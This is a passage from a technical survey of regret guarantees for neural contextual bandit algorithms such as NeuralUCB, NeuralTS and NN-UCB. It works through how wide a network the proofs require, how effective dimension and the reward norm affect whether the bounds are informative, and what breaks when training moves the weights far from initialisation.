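Apart from the last term in the bracket, this is essentially the ridge bound $2\gamma_T\sqrt{2TD_T}$ with slightly larger constants. The number of weights does not appear in it. Zhou and colleagues write $D=\tilde d\log(1+n/\lambda)$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension, so for fixed $\nu$ and $S$ the regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. Whether this bound is less than $T$ depends on how large $\tilde d$ gets.

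The term with $J$ accounts for the error from stopping gradient descent early. With $T=10{,}000$, $L=2$, $\lambda=S=1$ and the unspecified constants set to 1, bringing this term below 1 takes about 580,000 gradient steps on the full dataset, and the algorithm retrains in every round. The theorem uses the convergence rate of the slowest direction, but most of the training error disappears much sooner.

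### The proof as a chain of approximations

The learner builds its design matrix $Z_t$ from gradients at changing weights. The proof compares $Z_t$ with $\bar Z_t$, the design matrix that NeuralUCB$_0$ would have built from the same inputs using only gradients at $\theta_0$.

1. **The reward is linear in the initial gradients.** The kernel matrix is invertible, so some $\theta^*$ of length at most $S$ satisfies $h(x)=g(x)^\top\theta^*$ exactly, for every input on offer.
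2. **The trained weights are close to the ridge solution.** The displacement $\theta_t-\theta_0$ differs from the ridge estimate $\hat\theta_t$ for two reasons. Gradient descent may not have finished, and the network is not quite its linear approximation. At fixed $\lambda$ the second part shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$.
3. **The current gradients are close to the initial ones.** Since the weights stay within $2\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ of $\theta_0$, each gradient has changed by only a small fraction of its length. The matrices $Z_t$ and $\bar Z_t$ are therefore close, and so are their log-determinants.
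4. **The ridge bound applies to the linear problem.** With fixed features and an exactly linear reward, the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues puts $\theta^*$ within the ridge radius $\bar\gamma_t$ of $\hat\theta_t$, in the norm given by $\bar Z_t$.

The triangle inequality then joins these steps. The distance from the trained weights to $\theta^*$ is at most the distance from the trained weights to the ridge solution plus the distance from there to $\theta^*$. Measured in the norm that the learner can actually compute,

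$$\|\theta^*-(\theta_t-\theta_0)\|_{Z_t}\le\sqrt{1+\frac{\|Z_t-\bar Z_t\|}{\lambda}}\;\bar\gamma_t+\|Z_t\|\,\big\|(\theta_t-\theta_0)-\hat\theta_t\big\| .$$

An upper bound on the right-hand side is $\gamma_t$. The result is a genuine confidence set for $\theta^*$, centred on the trained network.

The regret argument is the earlier optimism argument with two more substitutions. The first replaces the gradient at $\theta_0$, which appears in the true reward, with the gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$, which appears in the bonus. This adds an error of order $S\,t^{1/6}m^{-1/6}$ in round $t$. The second replaces $g(x;\theta_{t-1})^\top(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0)$, which the linear argument needs, with the network's output, which appears in the score. This adds another error of order $t^{2/3}m^{-1/6}$. Both orders omit powers of $L$, logarithms and $\lambda$. The rest of the regret in round $t$ is at most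 $2\gamma_{t-1}$ times the unscaled bonus, and the determinant argument bounds the sum of the bonuses.

One more step removes the number of weights from the bound. The $T$ gradients the learner has collected are among the $n$ available, and including the others can only increase the determinant. So $\log(\det\bar Z_T/\det\lambda I)$ is at most $\log\det(I+G^\top G/\lambda)$, where the rows of $G$ are all $n$ gradients. For a wide network, this is at most $D+1$.

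### What goes into γ

The radius that NeuralUCB computes has the form

$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{1+\epsilon_Z}\,\Big(\nu\sqrt{\log\frac{\det Z_t}{\det\lambda I}+\epsilon_{\det}+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S\Big)+(\lambda+C_3tL)\big(\epsilon_{\rm opt}+\epsilon_{\rm lin}\big).$$

Setting all four $\epsilon$ terms to zero reduces $\gamma_t$ to the ridge radius, the only part that would remain at infinite width with complete training.

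The optimisation error is $\epsilon_{\rm opt}=(1-\eta m\lambda)^{J/2}\sqrt{t/\lambda}$, with $\eta$ in the paper's scaling. It shrinks with more gradient steps and does not depend on width.

The other three terms are linearisation errors. They shrink as the network widens and grow with the number of rounds and the depth, and more gradient steps do not reduce them. The term $\epsilon_Z$ allows for the difference between $Z_t$ and $\bar Z_t$ in measuring distances, and $\epsilon_{\det}$ allows for the difference between their log-determinants. The term $\epsilon_{\rm lin}$ is the gap between the trained weights and the ridge solution that would remain after unlimited training. It matters most because it is multiplied by $\lambda+C_3tL$, a bound on the largest eigenvalue of $Z_t$. A small error in the weights can be a large error in the $Z_t$ norm if it lies in a direction the learner has tried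 many times.

The learner corrects for linearisation error using worst-case formulas in $t$, $m$, $L$ and $\lambda$ rather than measurements, so it adds the same correction however far its weights have moved. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ in these formulas have no stated values, so nobody can run the algorithm exactly as written.

### How wide is wide enough

Set every constant to 1, take $\lambda=1$, and ignore the factor $\sqrt{\log m}$ that accompanies each linearisation error. All three errors shrink like $m^{-1/6}$, so each power of $t$ in an error becomes six powers of $t$ in the width. For $t=T=10{,}000$ and $L=2$:

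| Requirement | Size of the error | Width needed | For $T=10{,}000$, $L=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay in the ball | – | $T^7L^{21}$ | $2\times10^{34}$ |
| $\epsilon_Z\le1$ | $m^{-1/6}L^4t^{7/6}$ | $t^7L^{24}$ | $2\times10^{35}$ |
| $\epsilon_{\det}\le1$ | $m^{-1/6}L^4t^{5/3}$ | $t^{10}L^{24}$ | $2\times10^{47}$ |
| $tL\,\epsilon_{\rm lin}\le1$ | $m^{-1/6}L^{9/2}t^{19/6}$ | $t^{19}L^{27}$ | $10^{84}$ |

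The first row gives the width that Zhou and colleagues state in their lemma that $\theta^*$ lies in the confidence set. The lemma holds at that width because the set is so large that it excludes almost nothing. Substituting $m=T^7L^{21}$ into the last row gives an error of $T^2L$, which is $2\times10^8$ in the example. This error multiplies the bonuses, although rewards never exceed 1. The regret theorem needs a much smaller set, so the width must also satisfy the last row. This requires a much larger power, which the theorem includes under "polynomial".

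Part of the exponent 19 comes from two loose steps in the proof. The step that converts the gap in the weights to the $Z_t$ norm multiplies by $\|Z_t\|$, where $\sqrt{\|Z_t\|}$ would be enough, and this adds three powers of $t$ to the width. The formula for $\epsilon_{\rm lin}$ is also larger than the sum of its two errors by a factor of $\sqrt{t/\lambda}$, which adds another three. Tightening both steps leaves $t^{13}$, which at $t = 10^4$ is still $10^{52}$ before any factor for depth. With the rates of Salgia and colleagues, the width would be about $t^3$, or $10^{12}$, but their error bar requires inputs that are independent of the noise.

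With constants of 1, the last term of $\gamma_t$ for the width-20 network in Zhou and colleagues' simulations would be about $10^{14}$ after 10,000 rounds. The noise part of the ridge radius would be about 40 at most, since the network has only 420 weights. A learner using the full formula would ignore its predictions and always choose the option with the largest bonus. Zhou and colleagues instead used a constant $\gamma$ in the simulations, choosing the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They note that their bound on the width is probably not tight.

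The errors in the table are worst-case bounds, so a network of practical width may still behave linearly. But over 10,000 rounds, the theorem gives no guarantee for any network that anyone could build.

### NeuralTS: sampling instead of optimism

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by randomising. The learner draws a plausible reward for each option from a probability distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, apply this to the same network, and call the result NeuralTS. In round $t$ the learner draws, separately for each option,

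$$\tilde r_{t,a}\sim\mathcal N\Big(f(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1}),\;\gamma^2\,\lambda\,g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})\Big).$$

The theorem sets $\lambda=1+1/T$, so the standard deviation of the NeuralTS draw nearly equals the exploration bonus of NeuralUCB with multiplier $\gamma$. Both algorithms train the network in the same way. Their design matrices differ only in that NeuralTS computes the new gradient at the weights after retraining.

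Suppose one article has a predicted reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An optimistic learner that adds the standard deviation to each prediction scores them 0.7 and 0.8, and picks the second article. The sampling learner picks the second article about 38% of the time. If many readers are offered this pair before the next retraining, the sampling learner would show both articles, whereas the optimistic learner would show only the second.

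Most earlier Thompson-sampling methods for networks drew a random set of weights and computed every option's reward from it. NeuralTS, by Zhang and colleagues, draws each option's reward directly, which takes less computation when the network has a million weights. The draws are independent even for identical options, which would get the same reward from a single draw of the weights. If a site offers 1,000 nearly identical articles, the highest of their 1,000 draws will lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the prediction, so NeuralTS will choose from the group more often than it would choose one such article on its own. NeuralUCB doesn't have this effect because it gives identical options identical scores.

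The multiplier in the theorem is

$$\gamma=B+\nu\sqrt{D+2+2\log\tfrac1\delta},$$

where $B$ is at least $\sqrt{2h^\top K_\infty^{-1}h}$, as $S$ is for NeuralUCB. It resembles the ridge radius, but it stays the same in every round and depends on $D$, which involves the contexts of all future rounds. NeuralUCB instead computes a determinant from the data it has already collected.

The proof has to manage without guaranteed optimism. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's output is within $\gamma$ unscaled bonuses of the true reward in every round, plus a linearisation error $\epsilon(m)$. Given that, the draw for any option exceeds its true reward, less $\epsilon(m)$, with probability at least $1/(4e\sqrt\pi)$, or about 5%. So in at least about one round in 20, the best option gets an optimistic draw. Zhang and colleagues call an option saturated if its shortfall from the best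 option is large compared with its own uncertainty. They show that in each round the learner picks an unsaturated option with probability at least about 5%, and such a choice either costs little or teaches the learner something. Averaging over the randomness gives an expected regret in each round of at most a constant times

$$(1+c_t)\,\gamma\,\sqrt L\;\mathbb E\big[\min(\sigma_{t,a_t},1)\big]+\epsilon(m)+\frac1{t^2},\qquad c_t=\sqrt{4\log t+2\log K},$$

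where $\sigma_{t,a_t}$ is the standard deviation of the chosen option's draw divided by $\gamma$, and $K$ is the number of options. The total is again of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. The factor $c_t$, which is 6.3 for four options at round 10,000, allows for unusually high draws.

Zhang and colleagues give an explicit width condition under which their lemmas hold. At fixed $\lambda$, its largest term is of order $T^{13}L^{24}$, about $2\times10^{59}$ in the running example. Keeping the sum of the linearisation errors over all rounds below 1 requires a width of order $T^{19}$, as for NeuralUCB. Their experiments used a width of about 100, and they attribute the discrepancy to the limits of current NTK theory.

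Choosing the width also requires knowing the number of rounds $T$ in advance. When $T$ is unknown, Zhang and colleagues suggest restarting with a wider network each time the number of rounds doubles.

### NN-UCB: a trained prediction with a frozen bonus

Kassraie and Krause (2022), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, object to the changing gradients in NeuralUCB. In the Gaussian-process reading, the gradients define the prior, so a learner that recomputes them after every round has a different prior in every round. Their algorithm, NN-UCB, takes the prediction from the trained network and the bonus from the gradients at $\theta_0$:

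$$f(x;\theta_{t-1})+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{g(x)^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}g(x)} .$$

With these features, $Z_t$ is exactly the design matrix of a fixed linear model, and the kernel formula applies without stored gradients. For a given set of past inputs, the bonus does not depend on training. This is an advantage if the network is in the kernel regime. Otherwise, the bonus reflects nothing the network has learned about which inputs are similar, whereas NeuralUCB's newer gradients reflect some of it.

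Kassraie and Krause assume more about the reward function than Zhou and colleagues do. They require it to lie in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the infinite-width kernel, with a known bound on its norm. This excludes many bounded functions, but for those functions the $S$ in Zhou and colleagues' bound can keep growing with the number of rounds, so the two assumptions differ less than they appear to.

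The larger change is in how the proof handles adaptive choices. The ellipsoid argument pays for them with a radius that grows with the log-determinant. Kassraie and Krause prove their theorem for a modified algorithm, SupNN-UCB, which follows the approach of Valko and colleagues. It mixes in rounds of random exploration and computes the bounds only from the rewards of those rounds, which are independent given the inputs. The multiplier can then be small and constant, with

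$$\beta_t=2\log\frac{2TK}{\delta}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, four options and $\delta=0.05$, $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is about 5.3. The log-determinant then appears under a square root in the leading term of the regret bound. This term is $\sqrt{TD}$ up to logarithms, which is much smaller than the $D\sqrt T$ in the bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS when $D$ is large. However, the theorem covers only SupNN-UCB. The plain algorithm, which uses all the data, has no such guarantee.

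Their proof also requires an invertible kernel matrix, this time for the inputs the learner has chosen. Kassraie and Krause call this sufficient exploration and say it holds if the learner never chooses two identical inputs. That is plausible when every reader is different. In a problem with a few recurring contexts, a successful learner would choose the same best input repeatedly, making the matrix singular.

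At finite width, their regret bound contains a linearisation term of order $L^3T^{5/3}m^{-1/6}$ for fixed $\lambda$ and norm bound. Reducing this term below 1 requires a width of order $T^{10}L^{18}$, or about $3\times10^{45}$ for 10,000 rounds and $L=2$. Freezing the gradients in the bonus removes the errors caused by the changing design matrix, but the prediction still comes from a trained network that has to stay close to its linear approximation. Kassraie and Krause extend the result to convolutional networks with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, and do not expect the same rate for deeper convolutional networks.

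### The same condition in a 2026 proof

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, study a learner that shows a user two options at a time and finds out, possibly some rounds later, which one the user preferred. One test problem is choosing among 500 prompts for a language model. Their neural algorithm also takes its predictions from a trained network and its bonus from gradients at $\theta_0$, but it uses gradient differences, $g(x)-g(x')$, as features because a comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards. The learner first picks the option with the highest predicted reward, then picks the second by adding a bonus, computed relative to the first option, to each prediction.

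A logistic function turns the difference in rewards into a probability of preference, so no closed-form ridge estimate exists. Wang and colleagues keep the logistic function exact and linearise only the network inside it. The confidence radius then grows by a factor of one over the smallest slope of the logistic function. It no longer has a separate term for each linearisation error, because the width condition keeps their sum to at most 1 and the radius includes that 1.

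The width condition has barely changed since 2020. For the reward to be linear in the initial gradients, the width must be at least of order $T^4K^4L^6/\lambda_0^4$, as in Zhou and colleagues' proof. To control the change in the gradients, it must be at least of order $T^{14}L^{18}$ at fixed $\lambda$, again with a factor of $(\log m)^3$. For 10,000 rounds and $L=2$, that is about $3\times10^{61}$. Two further conditions contain $\tau$, the bound on how far the weights move. This bound falls as the width grows, so the conditions would be easy to satisfy as written. If $\tau$ is a misprint for $T$, which seems likely given the other conditions, the larger of the two is $T^{14}L^{21}$.

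## Effective dimension: when the guarantee is informative

The regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS depend on the effective dimension $\tilde d$ instead of the number of weights. They also depend on $S$, the user's upper limit on the norm of $\theta^*$. If $\tilde d$ or $S$ is too large, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret and is uninformative.

### Counting directions

Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K_\infty$, the infinite-width kernel matrix on all $n=TK$ inputs on offer ($T$ rounds, $K$ options). Zhou and colleagues define

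$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+K_\infty/\lambda)}{\log(1+n/\lambda)}=\frac{\sum_i\log(1+\mu_i/\lambda)}{\log(1+n/\lambda)}.$$

An eigenvalue far below $\lambda$ adds almost nothing to the sum, and an eigenvalue of $n$ adds exactly 1 to $\tilde d$. The numerator of $\tilde d$ is the $D$ in the regret theorem.

Take $\lambda=1$, $T=5{,}000$ and $K=2$, so that $n=10{,}000$, and suppose each input has kernel value 1 with itself. Two idealised cases mark the extremes:

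- If all the inputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 10,000 and the rest are 0, so $\tilde d=1$.
- If all the gradients are mutually orthogonal, $K_\infty$ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue adds $\log2$, so $D\approx6{,}931$ and $\tilde d\approx753$.

In the orthogonal case, $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is about 53,000, more than ten times the largest possible regret of 5,000. The theorem's full bound also includes constants and logarithms, which raise it to about 736,000 with $\nu=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, before adding the term in $S$.

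Real kernels do not reach these extremes exactly. Identical inputs make $K_\infty$ singular, and the theorem excludes singular kernels. Orthogonal inputs do not have orthogonal gradients in a two-layer ReLU network, because activations are never negative and their average is positive. In Zhou and colleagues' scaling, the kernel value is 1.5 for an input with itself and $1/\pi$ for two orthogonal inputs, which raises $\tilde d$ to about 848.

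With $S=1$, two options and training run to completion, the theorem's bound is below $T$ at 5,000 rounds only if $\tilde d$ is less than about 2.4. At a million rounds, $\tilde d$ must be less than about 39.

### Information gain

In the Gaussian-process interpretation, $\lambda$ is the noise variance and $\tfrac12\log\det(I+K_\infty/\lambda)$ is the information gain, which is the mutual information between the noisy rewards at these inputs and the true ones. In the orthogonal case, each noisy reward provides half a bit about the true reward at its own input and nothing about the others, so 10,000 rewards provide 5,000 bits. In the identical case, they provide 6.6 bits in total, because each new reward mostly repeats information from the earlier ones.

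Papers normalise this quantity differently. Salgia and colleagues omit the factor $\tfrac12$ from the information gain and use "effective dimension" for the sum of $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$. By that definition, the orthogonal case has dimension 5,000 instead of 753. The two definitions agree up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can determine whether a bound is below $T$.

A larger difference is which inputs the determinant covers. Zhou and colleagues use every input offered, so nobody can compute their $\tilde d$ before the last round. Kassraie and Krause use the largest information gain that any $T$ inputs could produce. This maximum can be bounded theoretically in advance, but it doesn't reflect any structure in the actual data. The 2026 paper *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* also takes a worst case for differences between pairs of options,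 over all sequences of contexts and pairs.

### The other hidden quantity

The norm $S$ measures how badly the rewards fit the kernel. In terms of the reward list $h$ and the unit eigenvectors $u_i$ that belong to $\mu_i$, the theorem's condition on $S$ is

$$S^2\ge2\,h^\top K_\infty^{-1}h=2\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(u_i^\top h)^2}{\mu_i}.$$

A reward pattern allows a smaller $S$ when it lies along eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with larger eigenvalues. For the 10,000 orthogonal inputs and the two-layer ReLU kernel, this matrix has one eigenvalue of about 3,184, for the pattern in which all inputs have the same reward. All its other eigenvalues are 1.18. If every expected reward is 0.5, $S$ can be as low as 1.3. If half the rewards are 0 and half are 1, the average is the same, but $S$ must be at least 65.

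For fixed $\nu$ and $\lambda$, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\tilde d\,T\max\{\tilde d,S^2\}}$, so a small $\tilde d$ is not enough if $S$ is large. A kernel with rapidly falling eigenvalues has a small $\tilde d$, but $S$ is large for any reward pattern outside the span of its few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

### A reward function that makes the bound linear

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, turned this tension into a lower bound on the NeuralUCB bound. Dropping constants, they write it as

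$$B=\sqrt T\,\big(D+S\sqrt{\lambda D}\big)$$

and prove that an adversary who fixes the inputs and rewards before the first round can force $B\ge\sqrt K\,T/\sqrt2$. With two options this equals $T$, the worst possible regret.

The proof looks at one eigenvector at a time. Direction $i$ adds $\log(1+\mu_i/\lambda)$ to $D$ and at least $\lambda(u_i^\top h)^2/\mu_i$ to $\lambda S^2$. If $\mu_i$ is large compared with $\lambda$, the first contribution is large, and if $\mu_i$ is small, the second is. Suppose every projection $|u_i^\top h|$ is at least some $\xi\le1$, and write $y_i=\lambda/\mu_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and $\log(1+z)\ge z/(1+z)$ then give

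$$B\ge\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{i=1}^{TK}\frac{1+\xi y_i}{1+y_i}\ge\xi\sqrt K\,T,$$

since each fraction is at least $\xi$ whatever the eigenvalue. Setting $\xi=1/\sqrt2$ gives the theorem.

Deb and colleagues describe the adversary's reward vector as being at 45° to every eigenvector. No such vector exists in more than two dimensions, because the squared cosines must add up to 1. The proof needs only projections of at least $1/\sqrt2$, which a long enough vector can have. For 10,000 inputs the vector needs a length of at least 71, and rewards between 0 and 1 can give a length of up to 100. This comparison doesn't settle whether such rewards exist for every kernel matrix, but for the identity matrix any rewards between 0.71 and 1 work.

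The identity matrix also shows that the guarantee can be empty even when the algorithm does well. If every expected reward is 1, all the projections onto the coordinate directions are 1 and $B$ is at least $\sqrt K\,T$, but NeuralUCB has zero regret because all choices are equally good. The headings in Deb and colleagues' appendix refer to linear regret for NeuralUCB, but the theorems there prove only that the upper bound can be empty, and leave open whether the algorithm ever does badly.

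A companion theorem covers any reward vector. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of $K_\infty$, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, then

$$B\ge\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt\kappa}\sqrt K\,T.$$

With 10,000 inputs and rewards of 0.5, $\|h\|=50$, so the bound is uninformative for two options unless $\kappa$ exceeds 5,000. A useful bound therefore requires a badly conditioned matrix, though bad conditioning alone is not sufficient.

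But the regret theorem also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is not too small. Every eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0$, so $D\ge n\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)$. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed as the rounds accumulate, $D$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound grows like $T^{3/2}$. At 5,000 rounds, $\tilde d\le2.4$ requires $\lambda_0$ below about 0.0022. The width needed for the reward to be linear in the gradients contains the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$, which is then at least $4\times10^{10}$, so an informative bound requires an even wider network.

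### Low-dimensional features

Even if real inputs are far from the worst case, as defenders of the guarantee usually argue, the regret bound can stay uninformative for many rounds. Zhou and colleagues proved that $\tilde d$ is at most the dimension of the kernel's feature space, provided no feature vector is longer than 1. For a 20-dimensional feature space and 10,000 inputs, this result and the determinant inequality give $\tilde d\le13.5$. The regret bound is then about 18,500 for 5,000 rounds, more than three times the maximum possible regret. With two options and $S=1$, the bound drops below $T$ after about 140,000 rounds.

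The ReLU tangent kernel has an infinite-dimensional feature space, so this result does not apply to it directly. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to gradients that lie nearly in a low-dimensional subspace, but this condition is strict. Each small eigenvalue $\mu$ outside the subspace adds about $\mu/\lambda$ to $D$, and these eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared distances of the feature vectors from the subspace. With $\lambda=1$, for 10,000 inputs to add no more than 1 to $D$, their typical distance from the subspace must be at most about 0.01. The permitted distance shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

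*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites both remarks to support the claim that $\tilde d$ can stay bounded.

In *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) study a learner that trains several networks on rewards with added random noise and follows one of them, picked at random, in each round. They call growth of $\tilde d$ at a rate of $\sqrt T$ or faster a known issue, and avoid it by assuming the same $K$ options in every round. With $K$ fixed inputs the kernel matrix has at most $K$ non-zero eigenvalues, so $\tilde d$ cannot exceed $K$ if kernel values are at most 1. Two orthogonal inputs, each repeated for 5,000 rounds, give $\tilde d\approx1.85$. The assumption is a substantial restriction, since under it a news site could not take into account who the reader is.

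### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Zhou and colleagues also point to kernels whose eigenvalues fall so fast that $\tilde d$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, but the tangent kernel of a ReLU network is not one of them. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, Kassraie and Krause report that the tangent kernel's $j$-th eigenvalue falls like $j^{-d/(d-1)}$. The kernel matrix on $n$ inputs has eigenvalues about $n$ times as large, so roughly the first $(n/\lambda)^{(d-1)/d}$ of them exceed $\lambda$. $D$ grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

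Kassraie and Krause proved that this growth rate is an upper limit for any inputs on the sphere. For $d=20$ the rate is $n^{0.95}$, which gives about 6,300 directions for 10,000 inputs. At this rate, the $D\sqrt T$ in the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS grows like $T^{1.45}$. Even for inputs on a circle ($d=2$) it grows like $T$, so these bounds guarantee nothing in general.

Low-dimensional inputs are not enough to make the bound informative. Suppose the 20 features of each article and reader depend linearly on only three numbers. The kernel depends only on the inputs' lengths and inner products, so the inputs behave like points on a sphere in three dimensions and $D$ can grow like $T^{2/3}$. The bound then grows like $T^{7/6}$, which is faster than $T$. It would grow more slowly if the inputs fell into a few tight clusters.

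The $\sqrt{TD}$ bound for SupNN-UCB eventually falls below $T$ in any dimension. But for $d=20$ the bound on average regret per round shrinks only as $T^{-1/40}$, so halving it takes $2^{40} \approx 10^{12}$ times as many rounds. In the orthogonal case with 5,000 rounds, $\sqrt{TD}$ is about 5,900, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 5,000.

For the smoother activations $\max\{z,0\}^s$, Salgia and colleagues derive a regret rate that corresponds to an information gain growing like $T^{(d-1)/(d+2s-2)}$. Multiplied by $\sqrt T$, as in the NeuralUCB bound, this gain grows more slowly than $T$ only if $s > d/2$. With 20 input features, the activation would have to be at least the eleventh power of a ReLU.

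### Is a bounded dimension just an assumption?

Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, object that work claiming $\sqrt T$ regret assumes an effective dimension that does not grow with $T$. They consider this a strong assumption because it amounts to treating the reward as linear on a low-dimensional subspace. The criticism applies more to the claims in abstracts than to the theorems. Zhou and colleagues' theorem holds for any $\tilde d$, but they state in the abstract that regret is of order $\sqrt T$, which follows only if $\tilde d$ stays nearly constant.

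Xu and colleagues avoid the tangent kernel by assuming more about the reward. Their reward function is a small ReLU network, a sum of $k$ neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie at least a fixed distance apart. The learner first explores at random until it has estimated every neuron's weight vector well enough to predict which neurons are active near the best option. The reward is then linear in $2kd$ known features, so the learner switches to an ordinary linear method.

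The resulting regret is of order $kd\sqrt T$ plus a term that does not depend on $T$. That term is very large because the exploration phase in the proof lasts at least of order $k^{13}d^7$ rounds, which is more than $10^{18}$ for five neurons and 20 features with all constants set to 1. The theorem shows that the $\sqrt T$ rate is possible for such rewards, but it gives no guarantee over any realistic number of rounds.

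### Bounds without an effective dimension

Another way out is to drop the confidence set. Deb and colleagues build on a method that Foster and Rakhlin published in 2020, which needs only a model that predicts rewards well as data arrive. In each round the learner finds the option with the highest predicted reward $\hat r_{\max}$ and picks each other option $a$ with probability

$$\frac1{K+\omega\,(\hat r_{\max}-\hat r_a)},$$

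where $\omega$ is a tuning constant. The best-looking option gets the remaining probability. If two articles have predicted click rates of 0.10 and 0.05 and $\omega=100$, the learner shows the weaker one to one reader in seven. This requires no gradients for a bonus and no design matrix, and the inputs may be chosen adversarially.

The bandit regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\,R_{\rm sq}(T)}$, where $R_{\rm sq}(T)$ is the regression regret, the learner's total squared error minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For a linear model with $p$ weights, the regression regret is about $p\log(T/p)$, so the bound again depends on the number of weights. Deb and colleagues instead claim a regression regret of order $\log T$ for a wide network with small random perturbations of its output, which would make the bandit regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. They assume an invertible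 kernel matrix at initialisation, a width polynomial in $T$, and weights confined to a ball around $\theta_0$ with a radius of order $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$.

The $\log T$ claim cannot hold when rewards are noisy. A ball that large contains networks that fit all $T$ rewards perfectly, including the noise, so the best model in hindsight has almost no error. The proof concludes that the learner's total loss is also of order $\log T$. But if each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no prediction made beforehand can have an expected loss (half the squared error) below 1/8 per round. Over 10,000 rounds the total is at least 1,250, whereas $\log T$ is 9.2. This objection does not apply to the experiments, where the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, with no noise.

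A weaker bound that does not involve the effective dimension still holds. Ordinary online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, has a regression regret of order $\sqrt T$ against models in a ball of fixed size, so the bandit regret is of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 840 for 5,000 rounds and two options, which is smaller than $\tilde d\sqrt T$ when $\tilde d$ is above about 12. The bound still depends on $S$, because the regression regret grows with the distance from $\theta_0$ to weights that reproduce the reward function.

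EE-Net, a 2022 method that trains a second network to estimate the potential gain from exploring, also has a bound that does not depend on $\tilde d$, of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. According to Deb and colleagues, its proof requires the inputs in every round to be independent draws from one distribution, and the algorithm has to store every network it has trained. A news site whose readers change between morning and evening would violate the proof's requirement.

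## What changes when training moves the weights far from initialisation

The theorems for NeuralUCB and its relatives apply only to networks far wider than those used in practice. In networks of practical width, training may change the gradient features substantially. The learner can still compute a prediction and an exploration bonus, but the proofs no longer connect the bonus to the size of the prediction error.

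### Gradients from different weights in one matrix

NeuralUCB never updates the gradients already in its design matrix $Z$. If the features change, $Z$ combines feature vectors from different linear models. Each position in the vectors still refers to the same weight, but changing that weight no longer affects the output as it did when the old gradients were recorded.

A model with one weight shows how much this can matter. Let $f(x;\theta)=\theta^2x$, whose gradient is $2\theta x$, and set $\lambda=1$. Suppose the learner tries $x=1$ for 50 rounds and only then trains. (Zhou and colleagues retrained every 50 rounds in their simulations.) The unscaled bonus at $x=1$ depends on whether $Z$ holds the recorded gradients or gradients recomputed at the trained weight:

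| Starting weight | Reward | Trained weight | Bonus, recorded gradients | Bonus, recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.996 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.13 |

When the weight starts at 0.1, each recorded gradient is 0.2, and 50 of them add 2 to $Z$. Training makes the gradient ten times larger, so the learner treats a well-tested option as almost untested. When the weight starts at 1, the recorded gradients add 200 to $Z$, but the gradient after training is only 0.4. The bonus is nearly five times smaller than the one given by the linear model at the current weight.

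Recomputing the old gradients restores the single linear model, but the ridge noise bound then no longer applies. That bound requires the learner to fix each feature vector before seeing its reward. Recorded gradients meet this condition even if the network changes afterwards, though they lose the single linear model. Recomputed gradients do not meet it, because the current weights depend on every reward so far, including the noise.

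### A parameter for features that no longer exist

The proof shows that $\theta^*$ lies in the confidence set, but $\theta^*$ reproduces the rewards only when the gradients are taken at $\theta_0$. In the one-weight model that starts at 0.1, the linear model predicts $0.01+0.2u$ for a displacement $u$. This equals 1 at $\theta^*=4.95$, although the network's own weight only had to move by 0.90. With the trained gradient of 1.99, the displacement of 4.95 gives a prediction of about 9.9 instead of 1.

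The ridge confidence set around the trained weight does not contain $\theta^*$ in this example. The trained weight is 7.0 from $\theta^*$ in the norm of $Z$, while the ridge radius is 6.3 (with $\nu=1/2$, $\delta=0.05$ and $S=4.95$). For the model that starts at 1, the distance is 4.3 and the radius is 2.2. The intervals for the reward at $x=1$ contain the true value in both examples, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

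The prediction causes a separate problem. The proof replaces $g(x;\theta)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$ with the network's output and treats the difference as a small error. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, which implies

$$g(x;\theta)^\top\theta=L\,f(x;\theta).$$

If the trained weights are much larger than the initial weights, $\theta-\theta_0$ is close to $\theta$, and the expression in the proof is about $L$ times the output. For a three-layer network that predicts a reward of 0.3, the expression is about 0.9.

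The correction terms in $\gamma$ do not fix these problems, because the terms are valid only while the weights stay in the ball around $\theta_0$. Practitioners also use a constant $\gamma$, which omits the terms.

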